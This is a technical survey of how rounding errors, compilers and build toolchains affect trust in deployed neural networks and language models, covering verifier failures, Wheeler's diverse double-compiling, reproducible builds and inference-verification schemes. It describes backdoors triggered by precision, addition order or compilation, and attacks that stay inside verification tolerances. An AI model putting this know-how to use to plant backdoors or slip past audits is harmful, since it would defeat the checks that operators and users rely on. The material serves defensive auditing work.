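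For n = 4,096 in FP32, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², so the error is at most about 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute products. If the products have an average absolute value of 0.01, that sum is about 41 and the error is at most about 0.01. This is a negligible fraction of the result if all the products are positive, but it could be a tenth of the result if positive and negative products cancel and leave 0.1.

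In pure BF16, nu is 4,096 × 2⁻⁸ = 16, so the simpler formula no longer applies. The longer one allows an error of about 8.6 million times the sum of the absolute products. That bound is far too pessimistic, but pure BF16 can still produce large errors. If a program adds 4,096 ones in BF16, one after another, the total stops growing at 256.

Keeping the running total in FP32, as most GPU kernels do, avoids this. The product of two BF16 numbers fits exactly in FP32, apart from extremely large or small values. The FP32 bound then applies to the sum, and storing the result in BF16 adds one more rounding error of at most 0.4 percent. The FP32 bound assumes that the hardware rounds each addition to the nearest FP32 number. If it rounds in a fixed direction instead, u doubles.

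An error bound would have missed XLA's skipped conversions, as would a loose test tolerance, because the faulty answer is off by no more than one FP16 rounding. Only a bit-for-bit check can show that a program meant to measure rounding error works.

For ordinary layers, the bound can be compared with the logit margin. If the reference and the compiled model each compute every score to within 0.01 of its exact value, a score can differ by up to 0.02 between them, so the decision cannot change if the margin is above 0.04. In the language models that Cooper and colleagues measured, only about 0.4 percent of tokens would have a margin smaller than 0.04. However, every earlier layer also rounds, and later layers can magnify the resulting errors, so the bound is less useful than it would be if only the last layer rounded.

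### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Neural network verification has the same problem. A verifier usually tries to prove that no small change to an input, such as slightly brighter pixels, can change a classifier's decision. Many verifiers prove this for a network that computes in exact arithmetic, but the network people use rounds its results.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's result. They searched very close to the edge of the range in which a verifier could guarantee the network's decision, and found images that the verifier had declared safe but the running network misclassified. By changing a network's weights or architecture, they could also make CROWN, a verifier that calculates conservative bounds on a network's outputs instead of an exact answer, give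 wrong results.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) built backdoored networks that exploited numerical errors in the optimization software some verifiers use, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). Szász and colleagues repeated the test with current tools. Of the eight configurations that gave a result, three missed the backdoor. All three use such optimization software or a similar search. Verifiers that only calculate limits on the outputs, and round them outward, detected it.

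Even with outward rounding, a verifier's bounds may not contain what the deployed network returns. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which means that the bounds contain the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which means that they contain every output the deployed network may return, and a verifier can have the first without the second. They proved that if a device may add numbers in any order, bounds calculated for one order can exclude the result of another, even for a sum of constants.

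They then built five versions of a classifier for handwritten digits whose behaviour depended on numerical precision or on the order of additions. The backdoor needed no trigger in the image. In a version sensitive to precision, accuracy was 98.11 percent in one number format and 0.11 percent in the other. In a version sensitive to order, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on a GPU raised accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 percent.

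Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. The table shows how many configurations detected each backdoor, and how many of eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size activated it.

| Backdoor | Configurations that detected it | Environments that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to precision | 0 of 10 | Active in the targeted format |
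| Sensitive to order, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Sensitive to order, harder | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Sensitive to order, hardest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

The precision result is the most troubling because the attack worked and every configuration missed it. The hardest order-sensitive backdoor is weaker evidence because none of the eight environments activated it. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still find it, since nobody can list every order a complicated system might use. They suspect finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general.

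They also describe a case in which verification would work. If the deployed system always uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions, a verifier can follow that order step by step, and the limits it computes will contain the real output. This approach requires a runtime with deterministic kernels and a full record of the order they use. Many systems for serving language models have neither, and an update can change the order.

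### Carrying the bound through a whole network

Murray's certifier works even if the order of additions is unknown. It belongs to a family of tools that calculate a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. If the margin at an image is larger than the Lipschitz constant times the permitted change, the decision is safe in exact arithmetic. Strictly speaking, a network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move an output by a fixed step even when two inputs are almost identical.

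An earlier certifier of this kind, by Tobler and colleagues, had a formal proof of correctness and did its own calculations exactly. Murray found certified images that the 32-bit network classified differently after a permitted change. With ordinary models, this happened only when the permitted change was at most about 0.000002. At the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no such failures among the test images.

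When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the digit classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate and the old certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those approvals were false. The altered models for clothing (Fashion MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10) received 204 and 370 false approvals. These counts are minimums because the search could have missed some. The altered weights had almost the same effect in exact arithmetic as the originals, so the certifier could not detect the change.

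Murray's solution is to calculate a separate limit on the rounding error, layer by layer. Let D be the limit on the error entering a layer and r the greatest possible length of the layer's exact input, treated as a vector. Leaving out the small terms for biases and for numbers near zero, the limit on the error leaving the layer is

D_new = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) × D + κ‖|W|‖ × r

Here ‖W‖ is the most that the weight matrix W can stretch a vector, and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The factor κ is about (n + 1)u, or 0.00003 for a layer with 512 inputs in FP32. The first part of the formula is the old error after the layer stretches it, and the second is the new rounding error. The activation max(0, ·) adds no error because it never rounds.

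At the last layer, the calculation gives E, a limit on how far rounding can move the margin between two categories. The certifier approves an input if, for every competing category,

m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where m is the computed margin, L the Lipschitz constant and ε the permitted change. E₁ is the rounding limit at the original input, and E₂ covers every permitted input around it.

Murray tested this on six networks. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the certifier approved in three cases: in exact arithmetic, with FP32 rounding included, and with tighter limits obtained by also running the model in 64-bit arithmetic.

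| Model | Exact arithmetic | FP32 rounding | FP32 with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop, after seconds to minutes of preparation per model. The certifier rejected every false approval that Murray had found, and approved no inputs for the models with altered weights. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

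An auditor of compiled models could use the same reasoning with ε set to 0, although Murray doesn't use it this way. If the computed margin is more than 2E, any two programs that satisfy the rounding assumptions must make the same decision, whatever order they add in. E depends on the weights and the Euclidean length of the input, so an auditor could calculate it once for the longest input allowed, which has length 28 for images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1. If E were small, the auditor would know without searching for a trigger that, for every image, a rounding difference could change the decision only if it was already close. A model with hostile weights could not pass this test just by producing normal results on clean data, because the weights needed to magnify rounding would also make E large.

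This is practical for small networks in FP32, but not for large language models. Murray's networks have 5 to 12 hidden layers of at most 1,024 neurons and were trained to keep the Lipschitz constant low. The limits would probably be much looser for ordinary models. Suppose each layer can at most double the length of a vector but in practice leaves it about the same. After ten layers, the worst-case limit is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times too high. After the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, it would be about 10²⁴ times too high, which is more than any realistic margin could allow for.

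The method also doesn't yet cover smooth activation functions, the residual connections that carry a layer's input past it, or fused GPU kernels. At 16-bit precision, it approved nothing, even for the small networks. Murray expects it would help to model kernels that multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in FP32, but this would not remove the exaggeration that builds up over many layers.

Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks that compute with integers to avoid the problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits. The usual format multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits. A sum of 4,096 such products is at most 4,096 × 128 × 128, or about 67 million, well below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. A compiler could therefore reorder these sums without changing the result. In most quantized language models, however,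 the scaling factors between layers, the normalization steps and softmax still use floating-point numbers. An auditor would also have to inspect the quantized weights, since quantization can activate a backdoor that the original weights did not show.

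## Establishing that the toolchain matches its source

No tool can yet prove that all of a large language model's machine code matches its graph, so auditors still have to rely on the compilers. Reading an open-source compiler's code is useful only if the binary that runs was built from that code. Rebuilding the compiler using the old binary doesn't guarantee this if the old binary contains a Trojan horse like Thompson's.

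### Checking a compiler with another compiler

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect such a binary using a second, independent compiler. Henry Spencer had posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved that it works when they hold, and tried it on real compilers.

Let A be the suspect compiler binary, S its published source and T the independent compiler. In the simplest case, A's supplier claims to have made A by compiling S with a compiler that was itself built from S. The check has three steps:

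1. T compiles S, which produces a new compiler, B₁.
2. B₁ compiles S again, which produces B₂.
3. A trusted tool compares B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ will almost certainly differ from A, because T generates code in its own way. But if A matches S, then B₁ and A both implement S, so they should produce identical files from the same input.

Suppose S multiplies a number by 2 somewhere and contains a rule for translating such multiplications into a SHIFT instruction, while T translates them into ADD. The table shows what each binary contains if A is clean and if A contains a Trojan horse that reinserts itself.

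| | Honest A | Subverted A |
|---|---|---|
| A | SHIFT | SHIFT and Trojan |
| What A produces from S | SHIFT | SHIFT and Trojan |
| B₁, which T produces from S | ADD | ADD |
| B₂, which B₁ produces from S | SHIFT | SHIFT |
| Does B₂ match A? | Yes | No |

B₁ contains ADD because T built it, but it follows the rule in S and so writes SHIFT into B₂. The Trojan is not in B₂ because A was not used to build it. But when A recompiles its own source, it reproduces itself exactly, whether or not it contains the Trojan.

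Wheeler tested both cases with a pair of small Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one correct and one that inserted extra code when it compiled a login program. Both passed the ordinary test of recompiling themselves from the clean source. Double-compiling reproduced the correct binary exactly but not the subverted one, and a listing of the differences showed that the login program was the target.

A match means that A does what S describes, but S itself could be malicious, since a backdoor written openly in S would appear in both A and B₂. Somebody still has to read the source, although that is much easier than reading machine code.

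The result also depends on T, because the two binaries would match if T contained the same Trojan as A and inserted it into B₁. T may be malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't affect the test, so an attacker has to subvert two unrelated compilers in the same way. T can be slow, since it only has to compile one program, and a defender can keep it secret or repeat the test with several different compilers. T must support every language feature that S uses, and the compiler that S describes must be deterministic. The computer, the comparison tool and the copies of the source must be trustworthy too.

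To show that the method works on a large compiler, Wheeler applied it to the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as T, and the files matched bit for bit. He had built that copy of GCC himself, because Fedora Linux had not kept enough information to recreate the GCC binary it shipped. The match therefore doesn't show that the GCC binaries people were using at the time were clean.

His first attempts on GCC had failed for reasons unrelated to an attack. GCC stored the name of the working directory in its binary, and its build process reused a library from an earlier stage, which mixed the output of two compilers. Another compiler, TinyCC, stored 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left the last two unset, so their contents varied. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack until someone finds its cause.

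### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

Wheeler's method requires a reproducible build. *Re-Py-ducible Builds* (Cascadian, 2025) gives the standard definition, that anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the published files bit for bit. Outsiders can therefore check a release by rebuilding it, and their copy will differ from the supplier's if someone tampered with the supplier's build server.

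A reproducible build alone doesn't stop Thompson's attack. If the build environment includes a bugged compiler, everyone who rebuilds the program will get the same bugged binary.

Bootstrappable builds address this problem by removing the old compiler binary. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* defines software as bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a binary that nobody can build from source. Compilers usually fail this test because each version needs an earlier one. Developers get around this by starting with a program small enough to check by hand and using it to build a series of increasingly capable tools.

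In 2023, GNU Guix, a free operating system distribution, reduced the program its builds start from to 357 bytes. More than 22,000 nodes in its package graph now trace back to this program, hex0, which only converts hexadecimal text into bytes. For example, it converts the characters 58 into a single byte with that hexadecimal value, which on an x86 processor is an instruction that takes a value off the stack. The source of hex0 is a commented text file listing the program's bytes, so a person can compare the program with its source directly. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, and the series continues through a small C compiler and TinyCC to old and then newer versions of GCC.

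StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes a similar project that starts from 181 bytes. The project builds GCC 4.0.4, 4.7.4, 10.4.0 and 13.1.0 in turn, because the oldest can't compile the newest. It then builds LLVM, clang and Python, which XLA and TorchInductor need. Two maintainers build every package on different hardware, and StageX publishes it only if they get the same digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes.

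The trusted computing base of these builds includes more than the starting program. Guix still used a 25 MiB binary to run the first steps, and its developers listed the Linux kernel among the remaining problems. The StageX project says it uses no precompiled binaries, but its build commands run in a container tool on an existing operating system. A malicious kernel could change files as the compiler reads them. Such a change is harder to hide when two maintainers build on different machines, unless both machines run the same malicious kernel.

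### PyTorch, XLA and TVM

Wheeler's method can also check XLA, even though XLA can't compile itself, because the full version of the method covers compilers built by a different compiler. An auditor would compile clang's source with GCC, use the resulting clang to compile XLA's source, and compare the result with the released XLA binary. If the official clang had secretly added a malicious rule to XLA, the two binaries would differ. The equivalent check for TorchInductor would cover the Python interpreter that runs it and the C++ compiler it calls.

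A successful check would rule out only some of the attacks on compiled models. It would catch a malicious compiler binary whose published source is clean, which is one way an ImpNet attacker might reach users. It would not catch a malicious optimization pass that someone had contributed to the source, or weights prepared to exploit an uncompromised compiler's rounding.

Nobody appears to have published such a check of XLA, and the evidence that machine learning software builds reproducibly is patchy. PyTorch has the best record. When Guix's developers found that their PyTorch package was not reproducible, PyTorch's developers traced the problem to NNPACK, a bundled library. Courtès (2021) reported in *python-pytorch is not reproducible* that PyTorch became reproducible once Guix packaged NNPACK separately, but NNPACK itself remained unreproducible. Debian's PyTorch 2.6.0 package for 64-bit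 PCs passed a reproducibility test on March 15, 2025 (Reproducible Builds, *pytorch*). That test covered Debian's own build, so it provides little evidence about the official packages on PyPI.

Google's projects isolate the build from the developer's computer to make it reproducible. JAX's *Building from source* explains that JAX, which includes XLA, builds with a fixed copy of Python for this reason. Google's *Hermetic Toolchains for ML* does the same for C++ compilers and NVIDIA's CUDA tools, and says the results will be identical on any developer's machine. Isolation removes a common cause of differences, but it doesn't prove that an outsider could recreate a released package. It also doesn't show what NVIDIA's closed tools do, only that everyone uses the same version. There seems to be no public test of whether TVM's builds are reproducible.

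### Kernels that arrive already compiled

Many users never compile their kernels. Building them can take hours, so projects distribute machine code for common combinations of hardware and software. Hugging Face's *Why kernels?* describes a library that downloads the right build for the user's system from the company's Hub.

A downloaded kernel runs with all the privileges of the Python program that loads it (Hugging Face, *🤗 Kernels*, 2026), so it can do more than change a model's answers. By default, the Kernels library therefore loads kernels only from publishers that Hugging Face treats as trusted, and anyone who wants to publish kernels has to apply for permission. Publishers can also sign their kernels, which protects users if someone steals a publisher's Hub password. As of July 2026, however, the library did not check signatures when it loaded a kernel, so users had to check them with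 a separate command.

Hugging Face also wants users to be able to rebuild a kernel and compare it with the published one. Its build tool runs in a sandbox, and a lock file fixes the version of every dependency. The tool also writes the source version's identifier into each kernel, but this is unverified until someone rebuilds the kernel from that version. Hugging Face's *Security* describes full reproducibility as "a goal we are working toward".

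Other kernels come with less to check. FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models, publishes precompiled kernels on PyPI. Version 0.6.9 is a 295 MB file with no source package. Users can check their download against the digest listed on PyPI, but they can't use the digest to determine what the file contains. The kernels are in NVIDIA's machine code format, so checkers that read PTX, such as Volta, can't examine them directly.

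A TensorRT engine, the compiled form of a whole model, carries the same risk. NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source amounts to running untrusted native code, because the format has no sandbox. It advises users to load only engines they built themselves or received over a trusted, authenticated channel.

### Closed tools, run-time compilation and timing

Outsiders can't apply Wheeler's method to TensorRT's core, to ptxas or to cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, because they don't have the source. Even if someone built every open-source part of the toolchain from a 181-byte program, ptxas would still normally generate the final instructions for an NVIDIA GPU. As a partial solution, Wheeler suggests that a widely trusted organization examine the source privately, perform the check and publish the digests of the binaries that pass. NVIDIA could allow this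 without releasing its source to the public. Users would then know that their copy of ptxas matched some source code, but they would have to rely on the organization's account of what that code does.

TorchInductor and NVIDIA's driver generate code on the user's machine at run time, so checking the published compiler doesn't check that code. Apache TVM's *CUBIN Launcher Guide* describes a loader that accepts both precompiled GPU binaries and ones compiled at run time. An auditor could save the generated code, repeat the compilation on a trusted machine and compare the results, but this works only if the compiler makes the same choices both times.

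Autotuning often prevents bit-identical builds, because small variations in timing can change which kernel the compiler chooses. In XLA, a hot GPU or a busy operating system can be enough, according to OpenXLA. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* says that repeated TensorRT builds typically don't give bit-identical results. If 20 layers of a model each have two kernels that are almost equally fast, the builder could produce 2²⁰, or about a million, different legitimate engines from the same file. An auditor could therefore learn almost nothing from a mismatch between two builds.

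Both compilers can avoid the problem by saving the autotuner's choices and reusing them. TensorRT records them in an editable cache. XLA has a similar cache and an option that stops the compilation if any choice is missing from it, so the compiler can't go back to timing kernels. Users can also turn autotuning off in XLA, but the model may then run more slowly.

An auditor has to treat the saved kernel choices as part of the source, because someone who could edit them could select a kernel whose rounding an attacker's weights were designed to exploit.

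A reproducibility check compares compiled program files, not the results of running them, so a kernel whose results vary from run to run can still pass.

### Signatures and build records

Most users won't rebuild a compiler, so they rely on signed statements from people who have built or published one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing models. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of a signing tool, the signature covers a list of the model's files and their digests. To verify a model, the tool checks the signature and then recomputes the digests, which no longer match if someone has changed even one weight.

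NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. The signatures show that the files are the ones NVIDIA signed, but not whether the weights contain a backdoor or how a user's compiler will translate them. OpenSSF plans to add information about the training data and hardware, which would tell users more about a model's origin but would still be the signer's own account of how it made the model.

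Build records, known as provenance, are more relevant to compilers. SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, defines records of which service built a package, from which source and with which settings. PyPI accepts these records and also a simpler statement. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, the simpler statement lets users verify that a release came through a Trusted Publisher, a publishing route that the project has registered with PyPI.

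An attack in May 2026 showed that such records can be accurate and still fail to protect users. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral. The attackers' code ran inside TanStack's real build process, where it took the credentials used for signing. The records listed the correct repository, build service and release procedure, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

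The service that built these packages met only SLSA Level 2, which requires a hosted service and authenticated records, though some reports said that the packages had valid Level 3 records. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing keys out of the builds' reach. SLSA says that Level 3 would have blocked the attack, in which one build contaminated files that a later build reused. But neither Level 3 nor a match in Wheeler's test can show that the source is benign.

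Independently rebuilding the same TanStack source on separate machines would have been a useful second check. The rebuild would not have inherited the contaminated files, so if the build was reproducible, its output would have differed from the malicious release. The project could also have noticed that both build runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have exposed the attack within minutes.

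### Reviewing source written by AI agents

With all these methods, someone still has to review the source code, and AI agents, such as those that repair XLA, are adding more of it. Hugging Face has adapted its build tool for agents that write, compile and optimize kernels. *FlashInfer-Bench*, by Xing, Zhai and colleagues, describes a system for benchmarking and then deploying agents' kernels, though they note that integrating such kernels into real systems remains difficult.

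Under Hugging Face's security guidance, maintainers should review every changed line as if someone had stolen the contributor's credentials, even when the project already trusts that contributor. They should also refuse any contribution that includes compiled files, even if the source beside them looks fine, and compile the accepted source on their own machines. These rules make as much sense for an agent's patch as for a person's, but following them takes time, and an agent can produce patches much faster than a maintainer can read them.

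Reviewers can also miss malicious code even when they read it. Wheeler points to programming contests for writing harmful code that looks innocent. He recommends automatically reformatting code before review, which defeats tricks that rely on misleading layout, and using tools that highlight or forbid confusing constructs.

Reviewing only the latest version isn't enough either. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in one version of a compiler's source and is removed from the next. If the bad version compiles its successor, the Trojan can survive in the binary, and a reviewer who compares only the source from before and after the bad version will miss it. Wheeler's safest defence is to double-compile every release before anyone uses it as a compiler. The alternative is to examine every change, which becomes harder as agents submit more of them.

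SLSA's newer source records can help a project enforce its review rules. They show which identities were involved in a change and whether it met the project's review requirements, and users can refuse software that lacks such a record. The records don't measure how carefully anyone read the code, so a maintainer can satisfy a review requirement by approving an agent's patch after a few seconds.

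## Checking what ran, and what an auditor still trusts

Reviewing and rebuilding the compilers still leaves gaps, which auditors can narrow by checking the running system. They can test it, repeat its calculations elsewhere, or ask for cryptographic evidence of what it ran.

### Testing the system that users reach

The simplest rule is to run every evaluation on the compiled model, with the hardware, number format and settings that users will get. These settings include the load, because a language model server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects which kernels run and how they round. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a popular serving system, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. An evaluation that sends one request at a time therefore tests a slightly different model from the one that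 serves users at peak hours.

Tests on the deployed system catch faults that affect a fair share of requests, such as a wrong setting or a badly miscompiled kernel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version when calling external tools.

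Rare faults are much harder to catch. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fault affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, a tester needs about 3,000 random requests without a failure, and for 1 in a million, about 3 million. A backdoor's trigger may never appear in random requests. In one test in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, a compiled Llama-3.1-8B with hostile weights gave hostile answers to 63.7 percent of film reviews that contained the trigger and to none without it. Testing the compiled model meets one of the attack's two conditions, but the tester still has to find the trigger.

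The test setup doesn't always have to match exactly. When the researchers changed the compiler mode or the prompt format for Qwen3-8B, the attack still worked 69 to 83 percent of the time. Möller and colleagues' backdoors require a closer match, because each one depends on the kind of GPU.

### Repeating requests on a second stack

Auditors can also check the answers that users received. The operator records each request, its answer and the random seed. The auditor then reruns some requests on a second stack with a different compiler and, preferably, another manufacturer's hardware. An attacker who uses a backdoor has to put the trigger in a request, so the auditor doesn't need to guess it. If only the first stack has the backdoor, the two answers will differ.

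This works only for requests that the auditor replays. If the auditor picks 1 percent at random and the attacker sends k triggered requests, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is about 10 percent for 10 requests, 63 percent for 100 and 95 percent for 300. An attacker who needs a single wrong answer will usually escape.

Replaying an answer is faster than generating it, because a language model writes one token at a time, while the auditor already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of replaying at three to five times that of generating. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation. The project rewarded valid work and penalized invalid work, and the computers' owners couldn't tell which answers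 it would check, so cheating on any answer was risky.

The two stacks must not share components that could corrupt the answers. TorchInductor and TVM are different compilers, but on NVIDIA hardware both normally rely on ptxas, so a fault in ptxas could affect both answers in the same way. A conventional backdoor in the weights would also produce matching answers, because it works on any stack.

### Making the bits match

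An exact comparison is the easiest, but ordinary servers don't reproduce even their own results. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the company attributes the differences to changing server load, which changes the batch size.

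Its remedy was to write batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The server must also split long prompts at consistent points. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example in which two prompts of 6,000 tokens each arrive at a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The attention kernel works on pieces of 2,048 tokens. The server would normally take all of the first prompt and fill the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second. That cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, at a point that depends on the length of another user's prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts it at 2,048 instead.

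SGLang introduced this mode in September 2025, and vLLM also has one. vLLM's *batch invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. Both modes are slow because they don't use many of the fastest kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request for a deterministic answer cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56 percent, slowing other users' requests too.

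Later systems keep the fast kernels and control how the server uses them. Detent fixes the few values that the server uses to choose its kernels, such as the number of pieces an attention calculation is split into. *BlockLock* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) keep the shape of the batch fixed, so the same kernels run every time. *CoRun* reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. The table shows overhead relative to each system's standard mode, with figures from LMSYS, Xin and colleagues, and *BlockLock*.

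| Method | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels, 2025 | Qwen3-8B in vLLM | 61.5% slower |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 24 to 55% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Two larger models on four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Same two models | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Detent | Same two models | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |
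| BlockLock | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in vLLM | 5.4 to 6.9% more time |

Cost may therefore soon stop being the main obstacle, but the modes operators can switch on today don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the exact output scores of both systems under several conditions. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, both systems failed some comparisons in every category. The failures that matter most to auditors arose when comparing scores from generating an answer token by token with scores from processing the same answer in one pass, as a replay does. With one common attention kernel, vLLM's scores matched in only 5 of 384 cases.

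Qin and colleagues built a serving system, Vosti, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They proved that its scheduling and memory management cannot change a request's scores, and that its Triton kernels perform the same operations in the same order for every batch. The proof assumes that the Triton compiler is correct. They also point out that a deterministic system can be wrong. A server with an ImpNet-style backdoor could return the same bits every time, and a replay with the same compiled kernels would reproduce the backdoor.

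Exact replay is therefore good evidence that the operator used the agreed weights, settings and compiled code, but it provides little evidence that the compiled code is correct. To check that, the auditor needs a different stack, which usually rounds differently, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference in results to accept.

### Checks that allow for rounding

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into a 258-byte record. Large values work well because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. The auditor recalculates the 128 values and compares their exponents and mantissas (the significant digits) with those in the record. In BF16, the record fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ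 too much on average.

Ong and colleagues report no errors of either kind. At most 28 exponents differed between honest runs with different GPUs and attention kernels, while at least 67 differed when the operator secretly added an instruction to praise tacos. They expect smaller changes, such as a minor prompt edit or slight further training, to be much harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues explain a more basic limit of TOPLOC. It shows that the recorded values come from running the model on the text, but not that the model generated the text. A malicious runtime could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit a valid record.

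Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. When a language model picks tokens at random, many serving systems add random noise to every score and take the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the auditor's totals for three candidate tokens are

```
token:               A      B      C
score:             5.0    4.9    1.0
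noise:             0.3    0.5    0.2
total:             5.3    5.4    1.2
```

The auditor expects B. If the operator returned A, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the operator returned C, the gap is 4.2, which is very hard to explain that way. Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens.

In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. When the model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and several kinds of GPU counted as honest, it could not reliably detect a slightly higher temperature (the setting that controls randomness) or a bug that chose randomly between the two leading candidates for 1 percent of tokens. Both became detectable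 when the researchers gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

An auditor who uses a more independent second stack must accept a looser tolerance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs in Hugging Face's Transformers library differed from vLLM about as much as runs with the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left those Transformers runs out of their main results because accepting them as honest would have hidden real faults.

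### What can hide inside the tolerance

TOPLOC allows an average difference of 10 steps in the mantissa. In BF16, one step is 1/128 of the power of two at or below the number, so the largest values could be off by an average of 4 to 8 percent. This is far more than the error from a single BF16 rounding, which is at most 0.4 percent.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, measured whether an attacker could use such room. Their system records the values that pass between groups of layers and later recalculates some of the groups. They searched for small changes to the recorded values that would alter the model's prediction. In BF16, many of these changes were no larger than the rounding differences between honest runs. In FP32, those differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest harmful change, so they recommend FP32 as a minimum. They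 add that an operator would rarely have time to calculate such a change while a user waits.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for every operation in the model. If an auditor disputes a result, the two sides repeatedly divide the calculation until they reach a single operation on which they disagree. The tolerance can come from a worst-case rounding bound or from differences measured between real GPUs. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. Under strict worst-case bounds, an attacker could force a chosen wrong prediction in up to 58.6 percent of attempts on the language model BERT-large and 12.6 percent on Qwen3-8B. Under the measured tolerances, every attack failed, even when the tolerances were tripled, and 1,000 honest runs raised no false alarms.

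That zero is for attacks whose target was a randomly chosen token, which was usually far behind the leader. In the easiest group for Qwen3-8B, the attacks narrowed the gap by an average of 0.77, or 4.2 percent, so the typical gap was about 18. A shift of 0.77 would easily change the decision at the near-ties that Cooper and colleagues found, where the runner-up is within 0.1 of the leader. An attacker who stays within the tolerance probably can't choose the answer freely, but could choose between candidates that are almost tied.

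Hostile weights are a different problem for operation-by-operation checks. In the language models with backdoors that compilation activates, the eager and compiled versions compute almost identical values through the early and middle layers, then diverge sharply in the layers the attacker changed. Each operation may still be correct to within normal rounding, given the input it received. A check like TAO's could therefore pass every operation, and rightly clear whoever ran the model, even though the model gave the attacker's answer. The auditor also has to compare the two versions' final answers.

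### Signed measurements from the hardware

With hardware attestation, a chip produces signed evidence of the software it loaded. The chip computes a digest of each component as it loads and signs the digests with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the digests with those of approved software. Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose memory the operator can't read or change.

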